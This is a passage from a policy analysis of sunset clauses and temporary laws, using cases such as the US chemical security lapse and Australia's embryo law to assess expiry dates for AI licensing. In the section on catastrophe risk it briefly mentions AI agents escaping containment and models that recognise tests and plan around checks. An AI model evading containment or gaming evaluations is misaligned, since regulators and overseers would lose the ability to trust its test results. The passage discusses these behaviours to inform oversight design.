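The closest thing to a general count of what happens to temporary laws comes from Israel. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) summarises his study of temporary laws in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. They rose from 3.49% of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws he studied had expired, contrary to the common belief that such laws last for ever.

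This is good evidence that expiry dates can end laws, but weaker evidence that they end *unjustified* laws. Some temporary laws deal with a short-lived problem and expire when it is over. Bar-Siman-Tov found that the Knesset's practice did not fit the theory that legislators use temporary laws to experiment and regulate better. A licensing power with a staff, fee income and an industry used to its rules is more likely to have defenders when it is due to expire.

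### Passenger safety in commercial spaceflight

A ban on regulating can stay in force past its original expiry date, just as a power can. In 2004 Congress stopped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making rules to protect people who travel on private spacecraft. The agency could still protect people on the ground and act against a design or practice that had caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. Passengers would sign a statement that they understood the risks. Congress wanted the young industry to gain experience before officials wrote detailed rules, and supporters called the ban a "learning period".

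The US limit on the Federal Aviation Administration's power to regulate the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft was to last eight years, until December 2012. Congress extended it to 2015, then to 2023, and then by a few months at a time until a 2024 Act moved the date to 1 January 2028. If it ends then, it will have lasted 23 years.

Supporters of the extensions reasonably argued that the FAA had little experience on which to base its rules, because private companies had carried far fewer passengers than people expected in 2004. But the same argument is available whenever flights are rare, and a company has no reason to hurry. In October 2014 a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up, killing one of its pilots. A year later Congress extended the bar by about eight years. A renewal debate should have had to deal with the crash, even though it alone did not prove that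 passengers needed federal rules.

The companies had to win a vote each time, as the third premise requires. The extensions of 2012 and 2024 were easier to win because they were small parts of large aviation bills that Congress needed to pass for other reasons. Future space passengers were also too few and scattered to organise any opposition. A temporary bar on state AI laws would face much better organised opponents, including the states themselves, so it would probably be harder to extend quietly.

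### When duties and preemption expire together

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended safety duties and preemption on the same day, so a lapse would have deprived safety advocates of the duties and developers of preemption. Whether this makes renewal more likely depends on how much each side minds its loss.

Suppose developers value preemption at 10 points and the duties cost them 4. Safety advocates value the duties at 6, and preemption costs them 5. Compared with a lapse, the possible outcomes are then:

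| Outcome | Developers | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Congress renews both | +6 | +1 |
| Congress renews preemption only | +10 | −5 |
| Congress renews the duties only | −4 | +6 |
| Both lapse | 0 | 0 |

Each side would most like to renew its own half alone, but both prefer the whole package to a lapse. If either can block a bill it dislikes, they have good reason to renew both halves. The advocates are in a stronger bargaining position, because they would lose only 1 point from a lapse, while the developers would lose 6. They could ask for stricter audits in return for their support.

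The bargain depends heavily on what the states would do. If several large states were ready to pass strict laws, advocates might lose 8 points from preemption instead of 5, and they would rather let everything lapse. If no state seemed likely to act, preemption might be worth only 3 points to developers, who would be glad to let the duties end. The shared date therefore favours renewal when the threat of state regulation is strong enough to worry developers but too weak for advocates to rely on.

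Supporters of bundled expiry dates can call this ordinary compromise. Preemption gives developers a reason to keep accepting audits, and the weaker side gets another chance to improve the terms every few years. Under the FRONTIER Act, where neither the preemption nor the audit requirement expires, advocates who found the audits useless would have much less to bargain with.

The opposing view is that bundling the audits with preemption lets both sides avoid the question the expiry date was meant to raise. Developers would vote to renew the package to keep preemption, and advocates would do the same to keep the audits. Nobody would have to show that the audits found anything. The package could last for decades because each side feared losing its half, so the fourth premise would fail even though Congress voted on time.

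Bundling can also fail to secure renewal. Section 702 expired with the rest of its part of the surveillance Act, including sections that required a court order before agencies could target Americans abroad. Privacy advocates evidently thought that ending a power they disliked was worth losing this safeguard.

A worse possibility is hostage-taking, in which politicians block a renewal they want in order to win something else. This happened in Texas in 2017, when the legislature ended its regular session without extending the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, or four other licensing boards. Hardly anyone wanted to stop licensing doctors. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had held back a bill to extend the boards while he pressed the House to pass his measures on property tax and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called a special session, where legislators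 extended the boards. Neither of Patrick's measures became law that year.

The dispute over Pulte in June 2026 was a milder case, since the demand concerned the people who would run the surveillance. But both episodes suggest that the more a legislature needs a renewal, the more tempting it is to use that renewal as leverage for other demands. A renewal that bundled AI duties with preemption would be very tempting to use this way, because developers, safety groups and state governments would all have something at stake on the same day.

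Congress usually gets past a deadlock over renewal by attaching it to a must-pass bill, which again lets it renew a power without really deciding to. More than 25 civil society groups objected in November to putting the Section 702 renewal in the defence bill, arguing that Congress would skip a proper debate and vote. Supporters of the surveillance could answer that a separate bill had already failed. If Congress wanted to prevent an AI law that combines duties with preemption from being blocked for concessions or added to the defence bill, it could give the two parts different expiry dates. If preemption expired a year earlier, for instance, developers would have to defend it while the audits were still running, and Congress would have at least one set of audit results to discuss.

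## What happens when a regulator's power lapses

When Britain's power to register encryption providers lapsed in 2005, nobody lost a licence or a job, because the register had never opened. A lapse has larger effects when the power has been in use, because officials have inspections booked, companies hold permissions with years to run, and other people have come to rely on both.

Three American laws have lapsed while in use. Federal regulation of chemical plant security stopped in 2023 and has not resumed. Legal protections for companies that share information about cyberattacks have lapsed twice since September 2025, and Congress has revived them each time. Presidents used emergency powers to keep export controls, including those on encryption, in force without their statute for most of 24 years.

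### Chosen and accidental lapses

A lapse is deliberate if legislators consider renewing the power and decide to let it end, and accidental if most of them want to keep it but fail to renew it in time.

Congress as a whole almost certainly did not intend the chemical security programme to lapse. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The Senate could pass the bill quickly only if no member objected, and on 26 July Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky chose to let the programme lapse by objecting. The Senate then left for its recess, and by 28 July the programme had no legal authority.

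The lapse of Section 702 in June 2026 was largely a choice, since members of Congress withheld their votes knowing the power would end. The British lapse is harder to classify because ministers never announced a decision.

Whether a lapse is deliberate or accidental matters mainly for what happens afterwards. Legislators who choose a lapse can tell the regulator in advance what to do with its staff, records and unfinished cases. After an accidental lapse, nobody has a plan, and companies have to guess whether the power will return. A company might keep paying for extra guards for a few months in case it does, but it has less reason to after three years.

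### Chemical plants since July 2023

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards began in 2007. By 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, was responsible for them. Officials identified the sites where an attack or theft by terrorists would cause the most harm, based mainly on the quantity and concentration of dangerous chemicals. About 3,200 of roughly 45,000 sites qualified in 2023, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Each had to follow a security plan that met 18 standards, on matters such as fences, access and computer security. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order a site to correct faults.

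As soon as its authority lapsed, CISA could no longer inspect chemical sites, make companies report their chemicals or require them to follow their security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*. The agency encouraged companies to keep their security measures anyway. About 160 inspections a month went unscheduled, according to CISA figures reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). Earlier inspections had found problems such as unmonitored alarm systems and missing background checks.

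The end of compulsory reporting may matter more over time. Companies open new sites and change what they store, and CISA can no longer collect the information it needs to identify high-risk sites. If Congress restored the programme, officials would first have to find out which companies to regulate.

Companies have particularly missed the programme's vetting service. They could send CISA the names of people who worked near dangerous chemicals, and officials would check them against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't access. When the programme lapsed, officials were vetting about 500,000 people continuously and receiving about 9,000 names a month. Four months later, CISA estimated that companies had decided, without this check, whether to give about 36,000 employees access.

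The risk from those employees is small but not negligible. The department told GAO that vetting about 500,000 people had identified 13 on the watchlist, or roughly one in 38,000. At that rate, the first 36,000 unchecked employees would have included about one such person. By September 2026, about 330,000 checks would have been missed, enough to include eight or nine. These figures are rough because some names would have been repeats, and a person on the watchlist is not necessarily planning an attack. But the vetting had cost only about $500,000 a year.

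The chemical distributors' trade association complained that the lapse left sites to face national security threats "on their own", as quoted in Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* (2023). The six companies and three trade associations that GAO interviewed all named the loss of vetting as their most serious security problem since the lapse. The lapse freed these companies from restrictions, but it also ended a service that only the government could provide. Some may also have worried about competitors saving money on security, although GAO does not report this.

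No one knows how many sites have cut their security. CISA had not assessed the effects of the lapse by June 2026, and GAO could not use the old inspection data because CISA no longer kept it in a reliable form. The nine interviews are too few to represent 3,200 sites. GAO's report describes no attack that the old rules would have prevented, but this is weak evidence against the programme, because such attacks are so rare that three years without one would be likely with or without the rules.

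After the lapse, CISA expanded ChemLock, a voluntary programme that offered free site assessments and training. In 2025 the agency's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52, and it ended most of the on-site assessments. These losses came from the Trump administration's general cuts to the federal workforce, not from the lapse. But they show that a voluntary replacement can be fragile, because no law required CISA to keep ChemLock running.

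Congress had still not restored the programme when GAO reported in September 2026. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer vetting voluntarily, perhaps through an existing scheme that vets transport workers. The department refused, citing legal, privacy and cost problems.

### Cyberattack warnings and short extensions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from most of the legal risk of sharing information about cyberattacks. Without it, a company that warns its competitors about an attack might face an antitrust claim, a customer's lawsuit or a demand to disclose what it told the government. The Act resembles the part of a licensing law that exempts licence holders from a ban, so when it lapses the ordinary prohibitions apply again.

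The protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ended on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. On 12 November, the law that reopened the government restored them until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. They lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed an extension on 3 February that ran to 30 September. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that a further funding bill would move the date to 11 December, and Trump signed it on 2 September.

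The Act was due to expire again on 11 December 2026. According to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026), the House's version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate's would not. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would also have extended it, through fiscal 2035, but gave its own AI provisions only three years.

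Accounts of the damage differ. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that wants Congress to make the Act permanent, reports in *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) that sharing slowed during the six weeks of the first lapse. In the paper, the security chief of the health industry's sharing group says companies were less willing to tell the government about threats, and a software trade group says its members consulted lawyers more often before sharing. Michael Daniel, who runs another threat-sharing group, the Cyber Threat Alliance, had not seen "too much change" by October 2026, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining in, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

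Both accounts could be right, because the think tank was describing weeks with no protection and Daniel was mostly describing a year of short extensions. Companies that already share information have contracts and habits that can survive a gap, but companies new to sharing can easily wait until the law is settled. Neither source includes a count of the warnings companies sent before and after the lapse, so the size of the effect remains a guess.

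The government's computer system for exchanging warnings probably did not depend on the Act. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security had begun building the system under other powers. Companies could have kept using it during a lapse, but without the protections that made it safe to do so.

Congress later repaired part of the gap. Its February 2026 extension was retroactive to 30 September 2025, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), so a company that had shared a warning in October was protected after all. But the company could not have known in October that Congress would do this, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine was telling companies to check whether they could still share at all (*Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*,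 2025). Backdating protects companies that took the risk, but it doesn't help people who needed a warning that a more cautious company withheld.

### Export controls under emergency powers

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the Commerce Department require licences to export goods and software with both civilian and military uses. It expired on 20 August 1994. The day before, President Clinton signed an executive order to keep the licensing system going.

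Clinton used two other statutes after the export law expired. The National Emergencies Act allows a president to declare an emergency, which gives access to powers in other laws. One of those, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president control many dealings with foreign countries and their citizens. Clinton declared that the expiry had itself helped to create an emergency, and continued the existing regulations under the second Act. The U.S. Code (2014) lists this order and later ones that continued the export rules, and shows that they also covered existing licences. An exporter with a valid licence could therefore carry on much as before.

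Congress revived the Export Administration Act of 1979 in 2000, but only until 20 August 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (2002) records that President George W. Bush returned to emergency powers on 17 August. Congress did not pass a lasting replacement until the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. By then, export licensing had relied on emergency powers for about 23 of the previous 24 years.

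Encryption came under this system after the system's statute had expired. In late 1996 Clinton moved non-military encryption products from the State Department's arms controls to the Commerce Department. A programmer who wanted to publish strong encryption software on the internet, where foreigners could download it, might then need a licence under rules that existed only because of a declared emergency.

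Several people challenged the encryption rules in court. Philip Karn, an engineer who wanted to export source code on a disk, argued that the emergency statute gave the president no authority to license encryption software. The government replied that courts could not review the president's decision to use his emergency powers, and that the argument was wrong anyway. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, had more success with a free speech argument. A federal judge ruled for him in 1997 and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. Neither case established that a president is barred from using emergency powers to replace an expired law.

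The emergency statute was worse than the old Act in several ways. The U.S. *Senate Report 107-10* cited lower penalties and court challenges over the confidentiality of licensing information as problems. The old Act had expressly protected what companies wrote in their applications, but the emergency statute did not. Enforcement agents also lost their own powers to arrest and search, so they had to be sworn in as special deputy marshals.

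Exporters therefore still had to apply for licenses after the lapse, with less assurance that the government would keep their secrets. Supporters of strict controls lost out too, because the penalties were weaker. Emergency powers made it easier for Congress to put off a new law, because they prevented the worst consequences of having none.

A president might try to use the emergency statute in the same way if an AI licensing law expired. That statute is aimed at foreign threats and foreign dealings, so it would be an awkward basis for regulating an American company's release of a model to American customers. But the export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 ended access in the United States as well as abroad. CNAS also worries that without a statute, officials would still make demands of companies, but with much less certain legal authority. Britain's position after 2005 was clearer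 because its remaining encryption powers came from separate Acts of Parliament.

### What savings provisions preserve

Britain and the United States each have a general savings provision that prevents some of the confusion. It applies whenever a law ends, unless Parliament or Congress has indicated otherwise.

In Britain, section 16 of the Interpretation Act 1978 sets out what survives when a law is repealed, and subsection (2) extends this to temporary laws that expire. The end of a law does not undo what people properly did while it was in force. They keep the rights, privileges, obligations and liabilities they had under it. The courts can still punish someone for an offence committed before the law expired, and the authorities can begin an investigation afterwards.

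The American rule (1 U.S.C. 109) is narrower. It preserves penalties, forfeitures and liabilities already incurred, and treats the expired law as still in force to enforce them. It does not mention rights or privileges. A British company would therefore have a better argument than an American one that its licence should outlast the licensing Act, though neither would be wise to rely on general law for this.

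Even the British rule protects only rights that a person already has. In 1961 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Hong Kong, applied a similar provision to a leaseholder who was waiting for a decision on a rebuilding certificate when the law changed. It held that he had only a hope of getting the certificate, so the provision did not save his application. An AI developer whose licence application was pending on the closing date would probably be in the same position.

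The larger limit is that a savings provision applies only to the past. If a chemical company had incurred a penalty by June 2023, the American rule kept it liable. If the company took down a fence that August, it broke no duty under the programme, which had expired, and an inspector could not visit to check on the fence. A savings provision also does not pay inspectors' salaries, and experienced inspectors will find other work if they expect the programme to stay closed.

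Legislators can write a broader provision for a particular law, as they did for the information-sharing Act. Under that provision, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, all the Act's protections continue to apply to information that a company shared under the Act before it expired. A warning that a company sent on 29 September 2025 therefore stayed protected, but the Act did not cover one sent on 2 October until Congress backdated the law.

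### An AI licence when the law expires

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to release a frontier model without a federal licence, and sets the law to expire at the end of 2030. A developer who receives a three-year licence on 1 July 2029 will still have 18 months left on it at the law's expiry date. The licence's legal effect after that date depends on which parts of the law have ended.

If the prohibition and the licensing power end together, anyone may release a model on 1 January 2031. The developer no longer needs its licence, and the licence conditions, such as a duty to test for help with weapons, probably stop binding it. The government can still pursue a penalty the developer incurred in 2030, if it still has the staff. Companies that could not get a licence gain most. The licensed developer saves the cost of the conditions but loses its protection from those competitors, so it might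 support or oppose the lapse. The public loses whatever safety the conditions provided.

If only the power to grant licences ends, newcomers are shut out. Assuming its licence survives the end of the power that created it, the developer can continue until 30 June 2032. From the next day, releases are illegal for everyone. Existing licence holders benefit for 18 months, after which the result suits people who want to stop frontier AI altogether. Section 702 is similar in that, after a lapse, the government can keep using existing court approvals but cannot seek new ones.

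This case would be worse if each licence covered a single model, because the developer could keep selling its 2029 model but not replace it with a safer one. If the power to revoke licences also expired with the power to grant them, the regulator couldn't withdraw the model even after discovering that it was dangerous, and the law would protect a few companies from both competition and supervision.

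The June draft of the Great American AI Act put the duty to hire a licensed auditor in one expiring section and the power to license auditors in another. If Congress had renewed the duty but overlooked the power, developers would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day unless they hired from a list that nobody could add to, and the auditors on it could have charged almost anything.

If preemption ends while federal licensing continues, developers need a federal licence and must also obey state law. Preemption normally leaves state laws on the books but stops states from enforcing them, so old laws could apply again immediately unless the states had repealed them. Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office named the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would have "federalized". State governments gain from this kind of lapse, as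 do residents who want stricter rules. Large developers can afford lawyers for each state more easily than small ones can.

| What ends on 31 December 2030 | The licensed developer | A newcomer | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prohibition and the licensing power | Needs no licence | May release a model | Companies without licences |
| Only the power to grant licences | May continue until 30 June 2032 | May not release a model | Licence holders at first, then supporters of a ban |
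| Only preemption | Needs its licence and must obey state law | Must get a licence and obey state law | States, and supporters of stricter rules |
| All of them | Must obey state law only | Must obey state law only | Companies without licences in states with weak laws; states that want their own rules |

Someone who fears a catastrophe will probably think the first row is worst, and someone who fears monopoly will probably pick the second. But few people defend the second as a deliberate policy, and a drafter can avoid it by writing one section that ends both the prohibition and the power to grant licences on the same day, so that Congress can't easily renew one and forget the other.

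The law should also set out what happens to existing licences. One reasonable rule would keep the safety conditions in force for models already on the market until each licence expires. The regulator would keep its power to inspect and revoke until then, and licensed companies would keep paying the fees that fund this work. This would be unfair for a while, because newcomers would be free of conditions that still bound the licensed companies, but the alternative is to release everyone from their duties overnight.

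Accidental lapses need a different remedy. A rule like Canada's, which lets either House defer a repeal, would have saved the chemical security programme, since the House of Representatives had voted to keep it. An AI law could allow one six-month extension if either chamber of Congress has voted to renew it. The limit of one would matter, because Canada has deferred some repeals for many years. Under the US Constitution one chamber cannot extend a law alone, so Congress would have to include the extra six months in the original Act and make them conditional on the vote, and a court might still object. A simpler and legally safer version would give every expiry an automatic six-month wind-down, during which existing duties continue and the regulator still accepts applications but plans for closure.

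The drafter could let states pass laws during the final year of preemption that take effect only if preemption ends, so that developers know in advance which state laws they would face. The Act could also forbid the president to recreate an expired licence under another power, or allow it only for a short emergency. This would prevent another 23 years of export-style licensing by executive order after an expiry.

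Finally, the regulator should have to keep its inspection results in a usable form after it closes and give a copy to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. This would cost little, and it would have let GAO compare chemical plants before and after July 2023.

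## What legislators can learn before the expiry date

Some supporters of temporary laws see them as experiments. Legislators who are unsure whether a rule will work can try it for a few years, gather evidence, and then decide again. On this argument, a renewal vote is worth holding only if legislators know more by then than when they passed the law.

Gersen argues that expiry dates reduce errors, because the first law on an unfamiliar problem is quite likely to be wrong and a second decision lets Congress use what it has learned since. He compares this with venture capital, where investors pay a new company in stages so that they can stop if it does badly. The company has to reveal how it is doing to get the next payment. Likewise, a lobbyist who will need a committee's help again in three years has a reason not to mislead it now.

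Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks especially well. People tend to overestimate a danger that is vivid or recent, and politicians find it hard to resist a frightened public. A temporary law lets politicians act while the fear lasts without committing to the law for decades. He adds that people may have underestimated the danger before it appeared, so ignoring their fear could also be a mistake.

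He doesn't recommend expiry dates for every law. When legislators are probably right the first time, an expiry date makes them pass the same law twice, gives the law's opponents an easy chance to end it, and teaches legislators little. He also warns that companies may behave differently under a temporary law. An AI developer that expects licensing to last three years might hire consultants to get it through the tests instead of rebuilding its security, and the trial would then understate what a permanent licence could achieve.

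The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, wants future AI regulations to include expiry dates and compulsory reviews. It stresses the "option value" of information, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more facts arrive. The group links this idea to holding back from regulation. But an irreversible harm also closes off choices, so the same reasoning can support strict controls now, with a date for reconsidering them.

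### What a legal experiment needs

Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, gives a simple example of a legal experiment. A government lets drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends on certain motorways, then compares traffic and air quality there with those on roads where the ordinary limit still applies.

To learn much from such a trial, legislators have to do most of the work before it starts. They should state what they are testing and what would count as success. They need a comparison group that stays under the old rules during the trial, ideally chosen at random. They should also plan how to collect the data, name the evaluator, and say which results would justify ending or extending the trial. Then they have to wait for the results and act on them.

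An expiry date gives legislators almost no evidence of a law's effects. If a law covers the whole country for five years, they can compare those years only with earlier ones, when many other things were different too.

Governments often get these steps wrong. In 2019 the French Council of State, which advises the government on law, examined two decades of French experiments. According to Ranchordás, it found contradictory aims, badly chosen samples, and measures that officials extended to everyone before the evaluation was complete. Some experiments served only to support decisions ministers had already made.

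Her Dutch examples are no better. In 2012 the Netherlands freed dental prices across the whole country as an experiment, which left no comparison group. Politicians then ended it early under pressure and disregarded the regulator's preliminary evaluation. Another experiment let universities give doctoral students scholarships instead of employment contracts, but only the University of Groningen wanted to take part. A voluntary trial of AI licensing might have a similar problem, since the most careful developers would probably be the first to sign up.

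Legislators can also use a vague promise of review to get a bill passed. An article in JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, warns that they may win over opponents by promising a faithful review, and that the temporary law may then become permanent after a poor one.

### Australia's embryo research law

Australia came closer than Britain to a proper test. Its embryo research law had both an expiry date and a compulsory independent review, but they covered different things and came in the wrong order.

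Under the Parliament of Australia's *Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002* (2002), scientists needed a licence for most research on embryos left over from fertility treatment. Unlicensed use could lead to five years in prison. If the research might damage or destroy an embryo, licence holders could use only embryos created before 5 April 2002. That limit expired on 5 April 2005, but the licensing system had no expiry date. The lapse therefore gave licence holders more freedom, while the ban on unlicensed use remained.

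The Act also required an independent review as soon as possible after 19 December 2004, its second anniversary. The reviewers had to consider scientific developments and community standards, consult widely, and report to Parliament and to the heads of the federal and state governments. Even if they had started on the first possible day, they would have had only about 15 weeks before the limit expired.

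In January 2005 the prime minister, John Howard, asked the state premiers to keep the limit for another year. They refused, and he gave up in March (Trudinger, 2005, *PM backs down on stem cell research 'roadblock'*). There was little experience to review in any case, since the regulator had issued only a handful of licences, the first of them in 2004.

The government appointed the review committee on 17 June 2005 (Stobbs, 2006, *Lockhart Review into human cloning and research involving human embryos*), ten weeks after the limit lapsed. The regulator had received no new applications since the lapse, which O'Neill (2005), in *Stem cell review committee meets in Sydney*, attributed to researchers avoiding attention during the controversy. An observer could easily have mistaken their caution for a lack of interest in newer embryos.

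The committee, chaired by former judge John Lockhart, received over a thousand written submissions and made 54 recommendations in the Australian Government's *Legislation Review* (2005), published that December. It saw no need to restore the limit. Politicians had wanted the limit to allow time to set up licensing and inspection, which now worked, and the committee found no evidence that clinics were creating surplus embryos to supply researchers. It also found that the legal definition of an embryo began so early in fertilisation that it had stopped research on maturing eggs outside the body, an apparently unintended effect. That research might have spared some women hormone treatment.

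A few years of operation can answer questions like these, but they did not settle whether embryonic stem cells would lead to cures. The committee called many of the arguments on both sides speculative. It recommended letting scientists create cloned embryos for research under licence, while keeping cloning to produce a baby illegal. The recommendation rested heavily on the ethical judgement that the case for criminalising an activity is weaker when people disagree widely about whether it is wrong.

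The government at first rejected the cloning proposals. A second report, completed in June 2006, found no significant scientific change since 2002. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, the fertility specialist Robert Jansen replied that the restrictive law had prevented the research that would have produced advances. Both sides could therefore cite the lack of progress, either as a reason to leave the law unchanged or as a harm the law had caused.

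Howard eventually allowed members a conscience vote. Progress Educational Trust's *Australia's House of Representatives approves cloning bill* reports that the Senate passed the bill by 34 votes to 32 and the House by 82 to 62. The resulting Act of December 2006 states that it is based on the Lockhart recommendations.

This is good evidence that an independent review can change a law even when the prime minister dislikes its findings. It does little to support expiry dates, because Parliament acted on the review through an ordinary Act, 20 months after the limit had lapsed. If the drafters had set the expiry date a year after the review was due, the committee's findings could have informed the decision on the limit.

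### Trust in encryption and the risk of catastrophe

In 2000, British ministers needed to know whether businesses and their customers would trust an industry scheme. A few years of customer surveys and complaints could have shown this fairly well if ministers had said in advance what would count as success.

Licensing frontier AI raises harder questions, starting with how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of one is 2% a year without effective licensing and 1% a year with it. Three years would then pass without a catastrophe 94% of the time if licensing does nothing and 97% of the time if it works. Someone who began 50% confident that licensing works should be about 51% confident after three quiet years. Even 30 quiet years would raise this only to about 58%.

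Legislators can learn very little from a period without incidents, because they would expect one if the technology were safe, if it were dangerous but well licensed, or if it were dangerous and they had been lucky. Opponents will say the lack of incidents proves that licensing was unnecessary, and supporters will say that the licence kept everyone safe.

Smaller failures are more useful because they happen more often. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before an August 2026 event described by the legal research institute LawAI (2026). Over three years a regulator might collect enough such cases to see whether they were becoming rarer. It would still have to assume that small failures have similar causes to a catastrophe, which is plausible for escapes from containment but less so for help with a biological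 weapon, for example.

The number of known incidents also depends on what companies report. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and doubts about what the European reporting duty covers may be part of the reason. If a licensing law improved reporting, the number of known incidents could rise even as AI became safer. A legislature would do well to start collecting reports a year before licensing begins.

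Evaluations may also not measure danger at all. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on oversight of frontier AI, points out that older forms of inspection never had to deal with a system that "can read the check and plan around it". A model might pass because it is safe or because it recognises the test. Regulators could investigate part of this problem quickly by giving auditors models with a planted fault and counting how many auditors find it. A low count would be strong evidence that the audits are unreliable, but a high count would be only mildly reassuring, since real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

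Finally, legislators need something to compare licensing with to learn whether it prevents harm itself. AI laws vary widely among American states, which enacted almost 150 of them in 2025 out of more than 1,200 bills (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Researchers might use the differences to study deepfakes or hiring software, where much of the harm is local. The differences are less helpful for studying frontier models, because a developer usually releases the same model across the country. Federal preemption would also remove many of these differences.

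Even under a national licence, a regulator could choose at random which models receive an extra, unannounced audit. After three years, it would know whether these audits found faults that routine ones missed, and whether companies corrected them. There are too few frontier developers for this experiment to show whether audits prevent disasters.

Legislators would probably learn much more about the burdens of licensing than its benefits. They could see how long approvals took, what companies paid, and how many small developers gave up. The benefit would be disasters that did not happen, which nobody can count. A review that relied on measurable results would therefore tend to undervalue a licence that worked.

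### Experiments with AI rules

Current experiments with AI rules mostly avoid these difficulties by testing narrow products. Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024 lets a state office waive particular laws for a limited time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* describes a waiver for Doctronic's tool for reviewing repeat prescription requests, a job that Utah law normally gives to doctors. This is a promising subject for an experiment because repeat prescriptions are common, doctors' decisions provide a comparison, and a pharmacist or patient may catch a mistake before it does much harm.

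The EU's AI Act provides for similar arrangements, called regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under supervision. The European Commission was still working out the details in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

In *The Innovation State* (2015), Ranchordás argued that regulators who are unsure which rules are best should experiment in favour of innovation, unless their doubts concern risks to public health or safety. Much of the doubt about frontier AI concerns those risks, so her argument supports testing different safety rules more than it supports removing them all to see what happens.

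*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that officials revise the rules repeatedly, because no government should depend on a single forecast of AI progress up to 2030. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that some legal uncertainty is necessary, since companies and officials learn what an abstract duty requires by working it out in practice. Neither argument requires an expiry date, because a regulator with a permanent power can change its tests every year, although *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that an American agency would usually have to publish new licensing criteria and take comments first. An expiry date adds something only if legislators want to reconsider whether to have licensing at all.

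Legislators would need an independent evaluator to judge the whole licensing regime. Albergotti (2026) reported in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that California passed a law in September 2026 on independent verification organisations that can test frontier models before release. These organisations could supply valuable data, but they would be a poor choice of evaluator because firms that earn fees from compulsory audits would have a financial interest in keeping the audits compulsory. A public audit agency with access to their records would be better placed.

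### When the date is worth having

A small model can show how much the case for an expiry date depends on learning. All its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose Congress can pass the same licensing regime with or without an expiry date. The regime will turn out to be good with probability *p*, and otherwise bad. If it survives past the date, a good regime produces benefit *B* in the years that follow, and a bad one does harm *C*. Suppose also that results before the date are the same either way, so they don't affect the comparison.

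Without a date, assume that Congress always keeps a good regime and repeals a bad one with probability *q*. The regime's expected value is then

$$pB-(1-p)(1-q)C$$

With a date, Congress renews a good regime with probability *r* and lets a bad one lapse with probability *s*. The expected value becomes

$$prB-(1-p)(1-s)C$$

Subtracting the first from the second shows that the sunset clause is better when

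$$(1-p)C(s-q)>pB(1-r)$$

The left side is the gain from ending bad regimes that would otherwise have survived, and the right side is the loss when Congress fails to renew good ones.

If *p* is 0.5, *B* is 50, *C* is 30, *r* and *s* are both 0.8, and *q* is 0.2, the gain from a sunset clause is 0.5 × 30 × 0.6, or 9, and the loss is 0.5 × 50 × 0.2, or 5, so the sunset clause is better by 4. If a good regime is worth 150 instead, the loss rises to 15 and the permanent law is better by 6. The sunset clause would then be better only if the chance of renewing a good regime were above 0.88.

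| Case | Permanent law | Law with an expiry date | Difference made by the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good regime worth 50 | 13 | 17 | +4 |
| Good regime worth 150 | 63 | 57 | −6 |
| Good regime worth 50, but Congress renews 80% of regimes whether good or bad | 13 | 8 | −5 |

In the last row, Congress has learned nothing that affects its decision, so it renews bad regimes as often as good ones and *s* falls to 0.2. The expiry date then ends no more bad regimes than ordinary repeal would, and it still ends a fifth of the good ones. Three uneventful years of AI licensing could leave Congress close to this position.

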